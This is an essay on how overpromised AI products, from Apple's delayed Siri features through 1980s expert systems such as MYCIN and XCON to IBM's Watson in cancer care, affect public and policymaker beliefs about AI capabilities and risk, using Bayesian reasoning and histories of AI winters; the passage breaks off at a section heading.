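# How overpromised AI products affect public and policymaker perception of AI risk

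## What overpromising is and when it distorts the perception of risk

An overpromise about an artificial intelligence (AI) product is a public claim that it can do more than it can, or that it will do more by a stated date than it then does. For example, Apple showed a more capable version of Siri, its voice assistant, in June 2024 and advertised it when the iPhone 16 went on sale that September, according to MacRumors' *Apple to Pay $250 Million to Settle Class Action Over Delayed Siri* (2026). *Apple iPhone 16 Personalized Siri Investigation*, published by Lieff Cabraser, a law firm recruiting dissatisfied buyers, describes a commercial in which an iPhone user sees a half-familiar face and asks Siri for the name of the man from a café meeting a couple of months earlier, and Siri supplies it. The phones Apple shipped that autumn could not do this. In March 2025 Apple postponed the feature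 and withdrew the advertisements after they had run for months.

Apple agreed in May 2026 to pay $250 million to settle a class action covering about 37 million devices, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Some iPhone owners could get up to $95 payment after Apple agrees* (2026). Apple admitted no wrongdoing, and no court ruled on the claims. Apple argued that it had told buyers the features would arrive over time. The buyers' side ran a survey that estimated the price premium from the Siri marketing at 5.5%. Loeb & Loeb's *When AI Marketing Gets Ahead of AI Engineering* (2026) treats this figure with some caution because it comes from one party to the lawsuit. The rebuilt Siri finally reached users on 14 September 2026, according to Holt's *Siri AI is here as Apple releases iOS 27, macOS Golden Gate* (2026).

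The harm to Apple's customers was modest. They lost some money and waited two years. A larger question is how such episodes affect what people believe about AI, particularly about its dangers. Failed promises may plausibly lead the public and policymakers to discount later claims about what AI can do and later warnings about the harm it may cause, as people often say. But this description covers several different changes of belief, some of which would be perfectly reasonable.

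### Claims, warnings and hype

A capability claim says what an AI system can do or soon will do. Some of these claims can be checked on the day of sale. The FTC, the US consumer protection agency, alleged that Workado promoted its detector of AI-written text as 98% accurate, when independent testing on general-purpose text found 53%, close to the 50% a coin toss would score. Claims about the future are harder to check because the seller can move the date.

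A safety warning is a statement that a present or future AI system may cause serious harm. Most safety warnings contain a capability claim. For example, someone who warns that a model could help an amateur break into a power company's network is also claiming that the model has, or will soon have, considerable skill at hacking. People who doubt that claim will also doubt the warning.

Risk perception is how likely and how severe people judge a harm to be, as opposed to its measured frequency and severity. Their judgments can be higher or lower than the measured values.

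Scholars disagree about how to define hype. Thais (2024), in *Misrepresented Technological Solutions in Imagined Futures*, applies the word to any performance claim, capability narrative or system description that lacks empirical or rigorous theoretical support, so a single press release can qualify. Sociologists of expectations, who study how projections about a technology influence current funding and policy, define hype more narrowly. Vicsek, Feher and Nguyen (2026), in *Disappointment or hype?*, require both "hype rhetoric", meaning talk of revolutions and breakthroughs that heightens expectations, and a rise in media attention. The rise is relative, so fifty articles a year can be enough if earlier coverage was much thinner. Bareis (2026), in *Ask Me Anything*, similarly argues that a promoter cannot create hype without an audience of journalists and users who spread the promise.

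The two-part definition is more useful for questions about public belief, because an inflated claim that nobody hears cannot change anyone's mind. It also separates hype from overpromising, since a company can overpromise in a sales brochure without creating any hype, and a product that works as described can attract a lot of hype.

Researchers also disagree over whether hype includes fear. The sociology of expectations usually reserves the word for enthusiasm, as Vicsek and colleagues note, while other traditions extend it to dystopian predictions. Bareis counts talk of an AI apocalypse as part of the hype around chatbots. The technology scholar Lee Vinsel coined a separate word, "criti-hype", for criticism that accepts a seller's inflated claims and turns them into fears. Whether a company's warning about its own product counts as hype depends partly on which definition is used.

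The best-known account of how hype develops is the "hype cycle" from the consulting firm Gartner. Expectations climb to a Peak of Inflated Expectations, then drop into a Trough of Disillusionment as early adopters report poor performance and low returns. Expectations then recover along a Slope of Enlightenment and level off at a Plateau of Productivity. If this were a general law, disappointment with AI would be predictable and temporary.

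The evidence for such a law is poor. Dedehayir and Steinert (2016), in *The hype cycle model*, looked for the pattern in Gartner's own technology databases and found inconsistencies. van Lente, Spitters and Peine (2013), in *Comparing technological hype cycles*, studied the hypes around internet telephony, gene therapy and high-temperature superconductivity, and concluded that hype patterns "vary a lot". Critics have called the model a folk theory. Vicsek and colleagues report that expectations can pass through several rounds of hype and disappointment, and that rhetoric and media attention do not always move together. AI itself has had more than one "AI winter", a period in which funding and interest fall after disappointed expectations. Coverage of AI in three leading US newspapers peaked in 2019, declined, and surged again in 2023. *Deep Hype in Artificial General Intelligence* (2025)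 describes hype as sometimes leading to breakthroughs but often not.

The curve is still influential. *Modeling Hype*, a conference abstract, reports that decision makers often act as if hype cycles were real, though it calls the empirical evidence mixed. *Cutting Through the AI Hype* (Coyne, 2026), a University of Michigan policy brief, places AI near the peak of Gartner's curve and cautions public service organisations against adopting AI too soon. Much of the brief's advice, such as asking vendors for independent performance evaluations, would be sound without the curve. The curve adds a forecast that disappointment comes next, and a policymaker who accepts it has a reason to discount new capability claims before looking at the evidence.

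### Four effects on belief

While people still believe an overpromise, they perceive less risk than there is, and the main danger is that they trust the present product too much. For example, a driver may look away from the road because the name of a driver-assistance system suggests that the car drives itself. Such a system steers and controls speed, but a human must supervise it. *From tools to thieves* (2025), a study of public perceptions of AI, links excessive trust to over-reliance and inaccurate expectations of what AI can do. Thais adds that misguided policy becomes more likely when people overestimate a technology's capabilities.

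When an AI product fails to do what was promised, people may fear later, better products as a result. This is a form of spillover, in which people carry a judgement about one AI system over to other systems or to AI as a whole. Psychologists who study it in experiments call it algorithmic transference. People then perceive too much risk, which leads to what *From tools to thieves* describes as under-use and missed opportunities to improve people's lives.

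Overpromising can also make people disbelieve later claims about what AI can do. *The Almost Intelligent Revolution* (2026), a paper on the use of AI in democratic deliberation, treats overclaiming and underclaiming as opposite dangers. Overclaiming exaggerates what new tools can do, and vendors are especially prone to it. Underclaiming plays down their impact, for instance by saying that a language model has only learned to predict the next word. A person who was taken in by overclaiming may well turn to underclaiming. A legislator who did so would fail to prepare for abilities that already exist or soon will.

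Finally, people may disbelieve later safety warnings. One possible cause is source discounting, in which people give a speaker's new claims less weight because earlier ones proved false or self-serving. Another is a false-alarm effect, in which people respond less to warnings because the harm predicted by earlier warnings did not occur. A broken product promise can lead to source discounting, but it is not a false alarm because it was never a warning.

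The same person can easily fear later AI products, which raises perceived risk, and disbelieve warnings about AI, which lowers it. For example, someone may think AI is too unreliable to drive a car and, for the same reason, too weak to threaten anyone on a large scale. A survey that finds falling "trust in AI" therefore doesn't show which of these attitudes has grown.

### When discounting is justified

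A distortion is a change in belief that is larger or smaller than the evidence justifies, or in the wrong direction. A loss of trust is therefore not in itself a distortion. Probability theory makes this distinction fairly precise.

Suppose a listener thinks there is a 20% chance that some AI system can do a certain task. A careful source then claims that it can. This source makes such a claim 90% of the time when it is true and 10% of the time when it is false. Bayes' theorem, the standard rule for revising a belief in the light of new evidence, gives the listener's new belief:

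(0.2 × 0.9) / (0.2 × 0.9 + 0.8 × 0.1) = 0.18 / 0.26 ≈ 69%

Now suppose that the claim comes from a promoter, who also makes it 90% of the time when it is true, but makes it 60% of the time when it is false:

(0.2 × 0.9) / (0.2 × 0.9 + 0.8 × 0.6) = 0.18 / 0.66 ≈ 27%

In a hypothetical set of 100 claims, 20 are true and 80 are false. The careful source announces 18 of the true claims and 8 of the false ones. The promoter announces the same 18 true claims along with 48 false ones. Because most of the promoter's announcements are false, a listener who hardly reacts to them has made no mistake.

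Even the promoter's claim raises the belief slightly, from 20% to 27%. A listener who becomes less convinced after hearing it has overcorrected, unless the promoter makes the claim more often when it is false than when it is true.

Whether an old failure should count against a new claim depends on what the two have in common. If they share a source, the failure is evidence of how often that source makes false claims. If they share only an incentive, as when a rival company is selling a similar product, the failure is weaker evidence about the new source. If they share a technology, the failure instead lowers the listener's starting belief that the new claim is true. If the earlier failure cut that belief from 20% to 10%, even the careful source's claim would raise it only to 50%.

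If the new claim shares none of these, the old failure is no evidence about it, and discounting the claim because of that failure is a distortion. A listener who treats the careful source like the promoter will end up at 27% when the evidence supports 69%. The Siri episode is a good reason to doubt Apple's next demonstration video, but not to doubt an independent hospital trial of a quite different kind of system.

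Listeners often cannot tell what two products share. Coyne argues that technology companies use "AI" more as a marketing term than as an objective description, and the label covers many narrower technologies. Listeners may therefore assume that two products use the same technology because both are called "AI".

The same reasoning applies to safety warnings, with two complications. First, a company that oversold a product may have different incentives when it warns about it, because a warning can advertise the product's power but can also reduce sales. Second, a harm can be unlikely and still warrant action. A 27% chance that a phone will have a certain feature is a poor reason to buy it, but a 27% chance of grave harm may justify precautions.

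### Trust and the amplification of risk

Research on other hazards suggests that trust is easier to destroy than to create. In a 1993 study of nuclear power, the psychologist Paul Slovic found that negative events affected people's self-reported trust much more than positive events did, which he called the asymmetry principle. *Trust, the Asymmetry Principle, and the Role of Prior Beliefs* (Poortinga and Pidgeon, 2004) found the same imbalance in a British survey of 396 people about genetically modified food, but raised the possibility that prior beliefs play a part. *New Information and Social Trust* (2002) reports two surveys in which the effect of news depended on people's initial trust in the industry as well as on whether the news was good or bad. Some asymmetry is rational. The careful source and the promoter both make true claims 90% of the time, so a kept promise doesn't help tell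 them apart, while a broken one is six times as likely to come from the promoter. All three studies concern nuclear power or food, so applying them to AI is an inference.

The second idea, the social amplification of risk, concerns how a reaction spreads. *The Social Amplification of Risk* (Kasperson, Renn and colleagues, 1988) seeks to explain why events that experts consider minor sometimes cause strong public concern and large economic losses. In its framework, information about a hazard passes through "stations" such as scientists, news media, public agencies and circles of friends, each of which may strengthen or weaken the signal. The public's response can then affect other companies and technologies. When Switzerland recalled 200 tons of Vacherin Mont d'Or cheese because of bacterial contamination, worldwide consumption of the cheese fell by over 25%, including consumption of cheese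 from French producers, who had at first welcomed the recall. The paper suggests that the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant may even have increased concern about chemical manufacturing and genetic engineering. Signals can also weaken, as with the public's low interest in indoor radon. A disappointing product may also act as a signal, even though it is not an accident, because people interpret events partly as evidence of whether a technology's managers are competent and honest. The paper calls its account a "fledgling conceptual framework" and leaves open whether a later theory could predict which events would be amplified.

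They also rejected any division between "true" risk and socially "distorted" risk, arguing that experts' estimates of probability and magnitude leave out much that people reasonably care about, such as whether a risk is voluntary and whether its burdens are shared fairly. This is a fair objection to treating every disagreement between the public and experts as the public's mistake. It is a weaker objection to the Bayesian standard, which compares the change in a belief with the strength of the evidence that prompted it and doesn't require agreement on the size of the risk.

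## Expert systems in the 1980s

The AI boom of the 1980s rested largely on expert systems, programs that apply rules drawn from human specialists to a narrow problem, such as choosing an antibiotic or configuring a computer. Companies and governments invested heavily in them, but by the end of the decade many of the firms selling them were in trouble, and the US government had moved much of its funding elsewhere. People often cite the episode as proof that failed promises destroy belief in AI.

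### How the programs worked

*The Context of the MYCIN Experiments* explains that an expert system has two main parts. The knowledge base holds facts and if-then rules about a subject. The inference engine is a general program that applies those rules to a particular case. Because the two are separate, programmers can change the rules without rewriting the engine.

MYCIN, which a team at Stanford University built in the 1970s, advised doctors on treating serious infections. A laboratory usually needs a day or two to identify a bacterium, and a very sick patient may need a drug sooner, so doctors often have to guess from partial evidence. MYCIN had about 500 rules for this. One of them, which van Melle, in *The Structure of the MYCIN System*, reproduces, runs roughly as follows in plain English:

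> IF the organism's Gram stain (a dye test) is negative, and the organism is rod-shaped and grows without oxygen,
> THEN there is suggestive evidence (0.6) that it is *Bacteroides*.

MYCIN worked backwards from a goal. To identify an organism found in a patient's blood, it collected every rule that ended in a conclusion about identity and checked each rule's conditions. One rule concluded that the organism was *Bacteroides* if the stain was negative, the organism was a rod and it grew without oxygen. If MYCIN had no stain result, it looked for other rules that could supply one, and if those failed it asked the doctor. When all three conditions held, it recorded *Bacteroides* with a certainty factor of 0.6, on a scale from −1 (certainly false) to 1 (certainly true). If the doctor was certain of the first two conditions but only 0.8 certain of the third, MYCIN multiplied 0.6 by the lowest certainty,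 0.8, to get 0.48. Other rules might support other organisms, and MYCIN then chose drugs to cover the likely ones. When the program asked a question, the doctor could type WHY to see the rule it was trying to apply.

The rules took a lot of labor to write. A "knowledge engineer" interviewed specialists, drafted rules, ran them on test cases and went back to the specialists whenever the answer was wrong. According to Alex Roland and Philip Shiman's history of US military computing research, which *ARPA and SCI* reviews and quotes, MYCIN took 20 person-years to reach 475 rules, which is about two weeks of work per rule.

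The programs also had little other knowledge to use when their rules did not cover a case. The *Bacteroides* rule does not explain why those three facts point to that organism. MYCIN's developers acknowledged in *Major Lessons from This Work* that its rules did not separate chance associations from causes or definitions, and they thought the method best suited to "closed world" problems, which a limited vocabulary can describe completely. Senator (2026), in *Implications for AI Research*, lists the weaknesses that customers eventually discovered: unreliable answers at the edge of the rules (usually called brittleness), no common sense, no ability to learn, and high maintenance costs as the world changed.

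### Two systems that worked

An expert system could perform very well on a suitable problem. Yu, Fagan and colleagues (1979) tested MYCIN on ten difficult cases of meningitis from a county hospital in *An Evaluation of MYCIN's Advice*. A physician who did not know MYCIN's methods chose the cases. MYCIN, seven Stanford physicians and a medical student each recommended treatment from the same written summaries, and the researchers added the treatment the patients had received. Eight outside specialists rated all the recommendations without knowing who had made them or that one set came from a computer. The blinding mattered because an earlier, unblinded evaluation had been hard to interpret.

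| Source of the recommendation | Ratings of "acceptable" (out of 80) | Cases acceptable to most raters (out of 10) |
|---|---|---|
| MYCIN | 65% | 7 |
| Infectious-disease fellow | 60% | 5 |
| Treatment actually given | 57.5% | 7 |
| Five faculty specialists, average | 55.5% | 4.4 |
| Resident | 45% | 3 |
| Medical student | 30% | 1 |

MYCIN led the best faculty member by two ratings out of 80, so the result is better evidence that it matched specialists than that it beat them. Some of its low marks reflect disagreement among the raters. In one case, four raters prescribed penicillin, as MYCIN had, while the other four wanted a second drug as well and rejected its advice. Yu and colleagues named the small number of cases as the study's main limitation and called for trials in a clinical setting.

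The team planned to test MYCIN on hospital wards but never did, and retired its infectious-disease rules in 1978, according to *Major Lessons from This Work*. *eHealth and mHealth in Antimicrobial Stewardship*, a recent medical review, attributes this to the time needed to type in patient data, the lack of personal computers and ethical concerns. Senator adds that diagnosis is only a small part of a doctor's job, so automating it saved little. MYCIN could therefore perform well on its developers' tests and still be of no practical use to a hospital. The same problem reappeared decades later with IBM's Watson in cancer care.

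XCON reached daily use at Digital Equipment Corporation (DEC). DEC sold VAX computers in many configurations, and XCON turned each customer's order into a set of parts that would work together. John McDermott, a professor at Carnegie Mellon University, designed the program, originally called R1, and its first release had 480 rules. According to the historian Thomas Haigh's *How the AI Boom Went Bust* (2024), DEC estimated that XCON and a companion program cut its costs by over $40 million a year. By 1989 DEC also had 59 technical staff maintaining its expert systems. Other companies that had bought software to replace scarce experts also had to hire new experts to maintain it, and few could afford to.

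### What the promoters promised

Edward Feigenbaum, a Stanford professor and the best-known promoter of expert systems, held that a program with a few hundred well-chosen rules could match the decisions of a skilled professional. MYCIN gives this claim some support for a single, well-defined decision, but much less for a professional's whole job, which is what many listeners took the claim to cover. Roger Schank, an AI researcher at Yale, described meeting a property developer who wanted to build an industrial park for expert-system companies. When Schank told him that nobody yet knew how to put everything a person knows into a computer, the developer replied that this was exactly what expert systems were.

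In 1983 Feigenbaum and the writer Pamela McCorduck published *The Fifth Generation*, a book about Japan's plans for AI. Japan's Fifth Generation project, begun in 1981, joined government, industry and universities in an effort to make AI a reality by 1992. In *If It Works, It's Not AI*, a thesis on the AI companies of the period, Phillips (1999) judges that Feigenbaum set out to scare readers into action with inflated prose about Japan, and that he succeeded in raising interest and directing money into AI research. Feigenbaum called for a national programme modelled on the space shuttle. He stood to gain if readers believed him, because he had co-founded two companies that sold expert-system software, Teknowledge and IntelliCorp.

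The book combined a claim about AI's capabilities with a warning, but the harm it warned of was economic. Phillips notes that the fear of Japanese superiority in AI turned out to be unfounded. One later and much less threatening explanation for the Japanese project is that Western computers handled Japanese writing badly and Japan wanted machines that handled it better.

The US Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA) used the same fear to win money from Congress for its Strategic Computing Initiative, which began in 1983. The agency promised three military applications that would depend on expert systems: a self-driving land vehicle, an assistant for pilots, and a system to help commanders manage battles. Existing expert systems had about 2,000 rules and applied 50 to 100 a second. DARPA promised systems with 30,000 rules that would apply 12,000 a second, according to *ARPA and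 SCI*, along with computers capable of a billion arithmetic operations a second by 1992.

The plan assumed that the AI methods were ready and needed only faster hardware, which made the project look like an engineering problem. Other governments followed with the Alvey programme in Britain and ESPRIT in Europe. Private money came in too, and Senator puts commercial investment in expert systems at around $1 billion in 1985 alone.

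The most ambitious project of the period was Cyc, an attempt to write down everyday knowledge as rules. Its leader, Doug Lenat, estimated that encoding an encyclopedia's worth of knowledge would take about 2,000 person-years, after which the program could learn the rest by reading. Cyc has since grown to 30 million rules, but Haigh writes that Lenat's grand vision did not materialise.

### Warnings of disappointment

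AI researchers were worried at the height of the boom. In 1984 the American Association for Artificial Intelligence held a panel at its annual conference on whether expectations had risen too high. *The Dark Ages of AI* (McDermott, Waldrop and colleagues, 1985) printed the discussion. Drew McDermott of Yale (not the McDermott who designed XCON) spoke of "deep unease" among researchers with more than a few years in the field. He described a worst case for the next five years in which DARPA's vehicles fail to roll, Japan gives up, every start-up fails, and researchers hurriedly rename their projects because nobody will fund AI. Some colleagues already called this the "AI Winter", by analogy with nuclear winter. McDermott thought even a milder version was unlikely.

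The others on the panel were mostly calmer. Ron Ohlander, who represented DARPA, expected some failures and a commercial shakeout but thought government funding would probably grow. When an audience member reminded him that DARPA had cut speech recognition research in the 1970s after a project that people saw as a failure, Ohlander put the chances of a repeat at "nil".

John McDermott, XCON's designer, questioned the reasoning behind the worry. He considered several ways customers might expect too much and argued that in each case a disappointed customer would simply become better informed about what the technology could do. In effect, he was predicting that customers would revise their beliefs by about the right amount. When asked for successful systems other than his own, he named several but said he did not know how much companies were using them or how much money they saved.

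Schank thought that the general public's beliefs hardly mattered and that those of big business mattered a great deal. Large companies were filling AI groups with people who had read one book on the subject. When the groups disappointed, he predicted, company presidents would complain directly to senior officials at the Defense Department, and AI would get the blame whether or not it was at fault. He also admitted that he had contributed to the problem, and that his colleague Eugene Charniak had been right to tell him ten years earlier that he was promising too much.

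Drew McDermott was warning about research budgets, and AI does not hurt anyone in his scenario. People who ignored him risked losing money and careers.

### Warnings of danger

David Parnas, a software engineer with more than eight years' experience with military aircraft software, gave a different kind of warning. He sat on a panel advising the Strategic Defense Initiative (SDI), President Reagan's plan for a shield against nuclear missiles. SDI was separate from Strategic Computing, though promoters proposed AI for both. Fiala, an engineer at the contractor Rockwell International, argued that AI was advanced enough to supply 32% of the software for space applications and SDI.

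Parnas resigned from the panel on 28 June 1985 and explained why in eight short essays, published as *Software Aspects of Strategic Defense Systems* (1985). Engineers can trust a bridge partly because a small change in load produces a small change in stress, but a trivial difference in input can send a program down an entirely different path, and there are far too many paths to check. Programmers instead make software reliable by testing it under realistic conditions and repairing it in use. Nobody could test a missile shield against a real nuclear attack, and the war would end before anyone could fix a fault. The designers also would not know in advance what the enemy's missiles and decoys looked like.

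He did not think expert systems would help, and he called the rule-based approach "dangerous". Its practitioners add a rule whenever they find a case that the existing ones miss, which tends to make the program's behaviour hard to predict. An expert system also needs an expert to copy, and he doubted that any human could reliably tell warheads from decoys in flight. He complained that everyone cited the same success, XCON, and said he had read a report calling it a maintenance nightmare.

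Jacky and Computer Professionals for Social Responsibility, a campaigning group, sided with Parnas. Jacky's *Against artificial intelligence in weapons* collects his articles from the period, including one in *The Atlantic* in June 1985 that he believes was the first in a popular magazine to explain SDI's software problem. The group also held that nobody could debug the system. Part of the evidence for its position is *Computing for SDI* (1985), in which John McCarthy, one of the founders of AI, replies to Parnas and the group that no law of computer science prevents anyone from verifying even the most complex program.

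McCarthy's point is correct, but Parnas's argument did not depend on such a law. He argued that, in practice, nobody could be justifiably confident in this particular program. The mathematical proofs of correctness he had seen covered programs of well under 500 lines, and for missile defence nobody could write a trustworthy specification to check the program against.

Officials were not persuaded. The Eastport Study Group, a panel appointed to study the problem, concluded in *A Report to the Director, Strategic Defense Initiative Organization* (1986) that the necessary computing and software were within reach. Parnas reported that several people told him they knew the software could not be built but wanted the project to continue because it might pay for some good research. He asked whether it was honest to let the public and its representatives spend huge sums on that basis.

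The failure of expert systems was a reason to doubt warnings that assumed powerful AI, but it was also a reason to take Parnas's warning more seriously, because the danger he described came from relying on software that did not work. The 1980s therefore provide no clear test of whether broken promises make people dismiss warnings about powerful AI, since the most prominent technical warnings of the time were about other dangers.

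### The collapse

Makers of specialised hardware suffered early. Companies such as Symbolics and Lisp Machines Inc. sold expensive workstations designed to run Lisp, the main programming language of AI research. A History of AI's *Someone Said This Would Happen* recounts how cheaper general-purpose workstations from Sun and others overtook them, and Symbolics went bankrupt. The leading software firms sold "shells", inference engines without any rules. But acquiring the rules accounted for most of the cost of an expert system, and customers wanted finished products. Senator notes that none of the four leading firms, including Feigenbaum's two, exists today.

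DARPA abandoned its self-driving vehicle at the end of 1987. At about the same time, it was preparing to end its contracts with Teknowledge and IntelliCorp, which were supposed to produce the general-purpose expert system that the military applications depended on. The faster computers arrived, but the expert systems failed to scale up with them because rules multiplied and interacted faster than knowledge engineers could manage. The agency's leaders redirected the money to high-performance computing, and the scenario Drew McDermott had described as unlikely had largely come true, roughly on the schedule he had described.

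Overpromising was only one cause of the decline. Phillips lists failure to manage the expectations of customers and the press, but also inexperienced managers, confusion between selling products and selling consulting, software that did not fit customers' existing systems, and failure to notice the rise of the personal computer. Haigh adds the budget cuts of the Reagan years. He also compares expert systems with relational databases, which began at about the same time with similarly bold ideas and close links to universities. Databases became standard business software because companies could use them. The practical shortcomings of expert systems may therefore have done more damage than the promises made about them.

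Some of the work succeeded. Speech recognition made good progress under Strategic Computing. DART, a planning program that the military used for logistics in the 1991 Gulf War, saved the Defense Department more than the whole initiative had cost, according to Roland and Shiman's history.

Successes like these did little for the reputation of AI, partly because people stopped calling such programs AI. At the 1984 panel, a man from a large company said that his group was already replacing "expert systems" with "knowledge systems" and trying to drop "AI" altogether. Senator recalls research proposals that used "machine intelligence" or "decision support" instead. Phillips's interviewees told her that nobody called a program AI once it had succeeded. If only the failures keep the label, anyone who judges "AI" by its record will judge it too harshly.

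### One AI winter or two

Histories of AI usually treat the collapse of the 1980s as the second AI winter. The first followed two official reports: the American ALPAC report of 1966, which judged machine translation a failure, and the British Lighthill report of 1973, which strongly criticised university AI research. Senator follows this version and dates the first winter from the mid-1970s to 1980. Because a winter followed each boom, this history looks like a pattern and makes a third winter seem likely.

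Haigh argues that the first AI winter never happened. Prominent critics attacked AI from the late 1960s onwards, but he finds that the research community grew steadily through the 1970s. Phillips, however, reports that the Lighthill report led to funding cuts from which British AI took ten years to recover, and that DARPA's support for AI began to decline in the late 1970s. But Ohlander told the 1984 panel that most of DARPA's AI programme had survived the cut to speech research. Haigh's and Phillips's accounts are compatible if the cuts of the 1970s were severe in some places, notably Britain, but didn't stop the field as a whole from growing. Haigh's view also gets some support from the 1984 panel, which discussed an AI winter as something that might happen, rather than something its older members had already lived through.

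The AI winter that Haigh accepts was itself uneven. AI became a standard part of the computer science curriculum in 1991, in the middle of the slump, and in South Korea funding and publications rose. If he is right, the historical case for a regular cycle of promise, disappointment and withdrawal rests on a single clear example, which has several competing causes.

Senator nevertheless compares language models with the expert-systems boom. The similarities he lists include a rush of researchers into one method, heavy commercial investment, specialised hardware and many failed pilot projects. The differences are at least as large. Corporate investment in AI exceeded $252 billion in 2024, and some of the world's richest companies now make the hardware. Language models also learn from huge quantities of text, whereas expert systems were expensive because people had to write their rules by hand.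 Senator describes three ways a boom can end: disillusionment, a gradual settling into realistic use, or an "explosion" in which the technology meets or exceeds expectations, as the internet did. He thinks an explosion is possible for language models and does not predict another collapse. His advice that researchers should be careful about their claims holds in all three cases.

### What funders and the public believed

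The evidence about funders consists mainly of what they did with their money, since their documents are a poor guide to their beliefs. *ARPA and SCI* reports that people from DARPA, when asked by Roland and Shiman, could not name a single Strategic Computing document that a historian could take at face value. They said that every document distorted reality "in pursuit of some greater good". Promises made to Congress may therefore be better evidence of what officials thought would win support than of what they expected to happen.

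DARPA's spending suggests that it judged projects fairly selectively. It dropped the vehicle and the general-purpose expert system, which had failed, and moved towards high-performance computing, where it had seen progress. This was a reasonable response to the evidence. The better evidence that distrust spread to the rest of AI concerns employers. A History of AI reports that Usama Fayyad, who was completing an AI doctorate in 1991, remembered employers turning away everyone from the field. If his memory is accurate, companies were rejecting people for the failures of a method that many of those people did not use. But this is one man's recollection in a short secondary account.

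Avoidance of the "AI" label is also ambiguous evidence that the bust created a stigma. Researchers on neural networks, the approach behind today's language models, worked in those years under names such as "machine learning" and "pattern recognition". Haigh's explanation is that by the 1980s the field had defined "AI" around hand-written rules and symbols, and the major textbooks had excluded or dismissed neural networks before the collapse began.

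There is much less evidence about how the public perceived the risks of AI. The most detailed testimony comes from Mitchell Waldrop, a journalist at *Science* who spoke on the 1984 panel. He had just attended a seminar on AI that the writer Isaac Asimov organised for people from many walks of life, and he found their fears as exaggerated as their hopes. They worried about surveillance, manipulation, losing their jobs, and becoming cogs in a machine they could not control. Most of them did not distinguish AI from computers in general. McDermott and colleagues record that he advised researchers to take these fears seriously, since some of them were well founded.

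Waldrop's account, written before the collapse, is an impression of one small group, but it suggests that fear of AI and enthusiasm for it grew together, and that neither depended much on what expert systems could do. Phrase counts show that mentions of AI in books fell steeply in the 1990s, which may mean that people thought about its risks less often. The counts don't show whether people who did think about those risks thought they had shrunk.

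## IBM's Watson in cancer care

In February 2011 Watson, a question-answering program from IBM, beat two champions of the American television quiz *Jeopardy!*. In *Paging Dr. Watson*, Greenemeier reports that one of them, Ken Jennings, said he had not thought a few years earlier that a computer could play so well. IBM soon offered the technology to hospitals, most prominently for cancer care. In 2022 it sold the core assets of its health division to a private equity firm.

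### Why the quiz was a poor test

A *Jeopardy!* clue usually has one answer, written in advance, and the host immediately says whether a contestant has found it. Watson could analyse the wording of a clue, search a huge store of text and reply in under three seconds.

Cancer treatment is a different kind of problem, as the medical news site STAT found in its September 2017 investigation of IBM's main cancer product. Scientific American also ran the investigation, under the title *IBM Pitched Its Watson Supercomputer as a Revolution in Cancer Care*. Specialists often disagree about the same patient, especially when a first treatment has failed and the evidence is thin. The facts of a case are scattered through medical records full of acronyms, shorthand and mistakes. Correct answers also go out of date. Mark Kris, who led Watson's training at Memorial Sloan Kettering Cancer Center in New York,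 recalled that the guidelines for every patient with metastatic lung cancer changed within a week of one conference presentation. Doctors may wait years for a result and still not know how the patient would have done on another drug.

People tend to read too much into a machine's success at tasks that humans find hard, and IBM's publicity encouraged them to. Some of its early statements were modest. In 2012 its chief medical scientist, Martin Kohn, told hospital staff that Watson would help them make better decisions but would not decide for them, as MPR News' *IBM hopes its Watson will become doctor's sidekick* (2012) reported. In a set of slides, IBM (2013) justified its move into cancer partly by stating that 20–44% of cases are misdiagnosed at first. But the product it later sold recommended treatments for patients who already had a diagnosis. By 2016 the chief executive, Ginni Rometty,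 was telling a health care congress that "Cognitive computing", IBM's name for systems like Watson, "is the future of healthcare", according to Healthcare Innovation's *IBM CEO Ginni Rometty* (2016).

### How Watson for Oncology made a recommendation

Watson for Oncology came out of a 2012 agreement between IBM and Memorial Sloan Kettering. Hospitals paid between $200 and $1,000 per patient for Watson products. At Jupiter Medical Center in Florida, a nurse spent about 90 minutes a week typing in patients' details and then clicked a button labelled "Ask Watson". The program returned a colour-coded list of treatments, with green for recommended, orange for options to consider and red for treatments to avoid. It also displayed studies and background information about the treatments.

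The ranking came from doctors at Memorial Sloan Kettering, who decided what patient information Watson needed and what it should then recommend. A separate literature search supplied supporting material. A user could easily assume that Watson had instead worked out the ranking by reading the studies.

STAT's reporters watched three specialists and five IBM engineers hold a training session on bladder cancer. The group had to decide what Watson should recommend when a cancer had persisted through six rounds of chemotherapy. The surgeon said that removing the bladder seldom cured such patients. The group then considered more chemotherapy combined with radiation. The radiation specialist pointed out that they did not have a trial to support every choice and could not always tell whether an option deserved green, but the group still had to choose a colour.

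The doctors were open about their influence. Andrew Seidman, one of the lead trainers, called it "a very unapologetic bias" and argued that long experience was the next best thing to a randomised trial. The training did not teach Watson to base its advice on which patients had lived longer, so it could reproduce the hospital's preferences but could not discover a better treatment.

Watson therefore resembled the expert systems of the 1980s in many ways, though MYCIN could show a doctor the rule it was applying. Taewoo Kang, a breast cancer surgeon in South Korea, said Watson sometimes recommended a taxane, a type of chemotherapy, for patients whose cancer had not reached the lymph nodes. He normally used taxanes only when the cancer had spread there, and the study Watson cited was of patients in whom it had. Kang could not find out why Watson made these recommendations. Training Watson was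 also slow, as writing rules for expert systems had been, and after nearly six years the trainers had covered seven types of cancer.

### The MD Anderson audit

IBM's first showpiece in cancer care was a separate system, the Oncology Expert Advisor, which the University of Texas's MD Anderson Cancer Center in Houston began building with Watson's technology in 2012. The software was meant to analyse the records of lung cancer and leukemia patients so that clinicians could "offer care advice and match patients with clinical trials", according to a university audit quoted in ITPro's *University of Texas pulls plug on IBM Big Data project* (2017). IBM ended its support in September 2016, and the audit appeared in January 2017.

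MD Anderson spent $62.1 million on its Watson project, according to The Cancer Letter's *Audit* (2017). OPEN MINDS's *University Of Texas Ends Cancer Collaboration Project With IBM* reports that the hospital never put the system into use. Nobody had adapted it to the hospital's newest record system, so it could not work with current patient data.

The audit is weaker evidence about the technology than the sum suggests. The UT System Audit Office (2017) lists the audit as a special review of procurement, and the main criticisms concern how MD Anderson bought and paid for the work. According to Xconomy's *UT’s Lynda Chin Responds to Flap Over MD Anderson and Watson Project*, the auditors faulted the project's leader, Lynda Chin, for signing contracts without authority and paying invoices for services that contractors had not delivered. Chin denied paying for undelivered services, described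 the project as an experiment and called it "a success technically".

Chin told STAT that teaching a machine to read medical records had proved much harder than anyone expected. She also had too few patients to learn from. Even 10,000 people with lung cancer is a small number once researchers divide them into groups that respond differently to a drug, and no network of hospitals existed to supply more. Finding such groups might have made Watson the source of discoveries that IBM advertised.

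### IBM's claims and its internal documents

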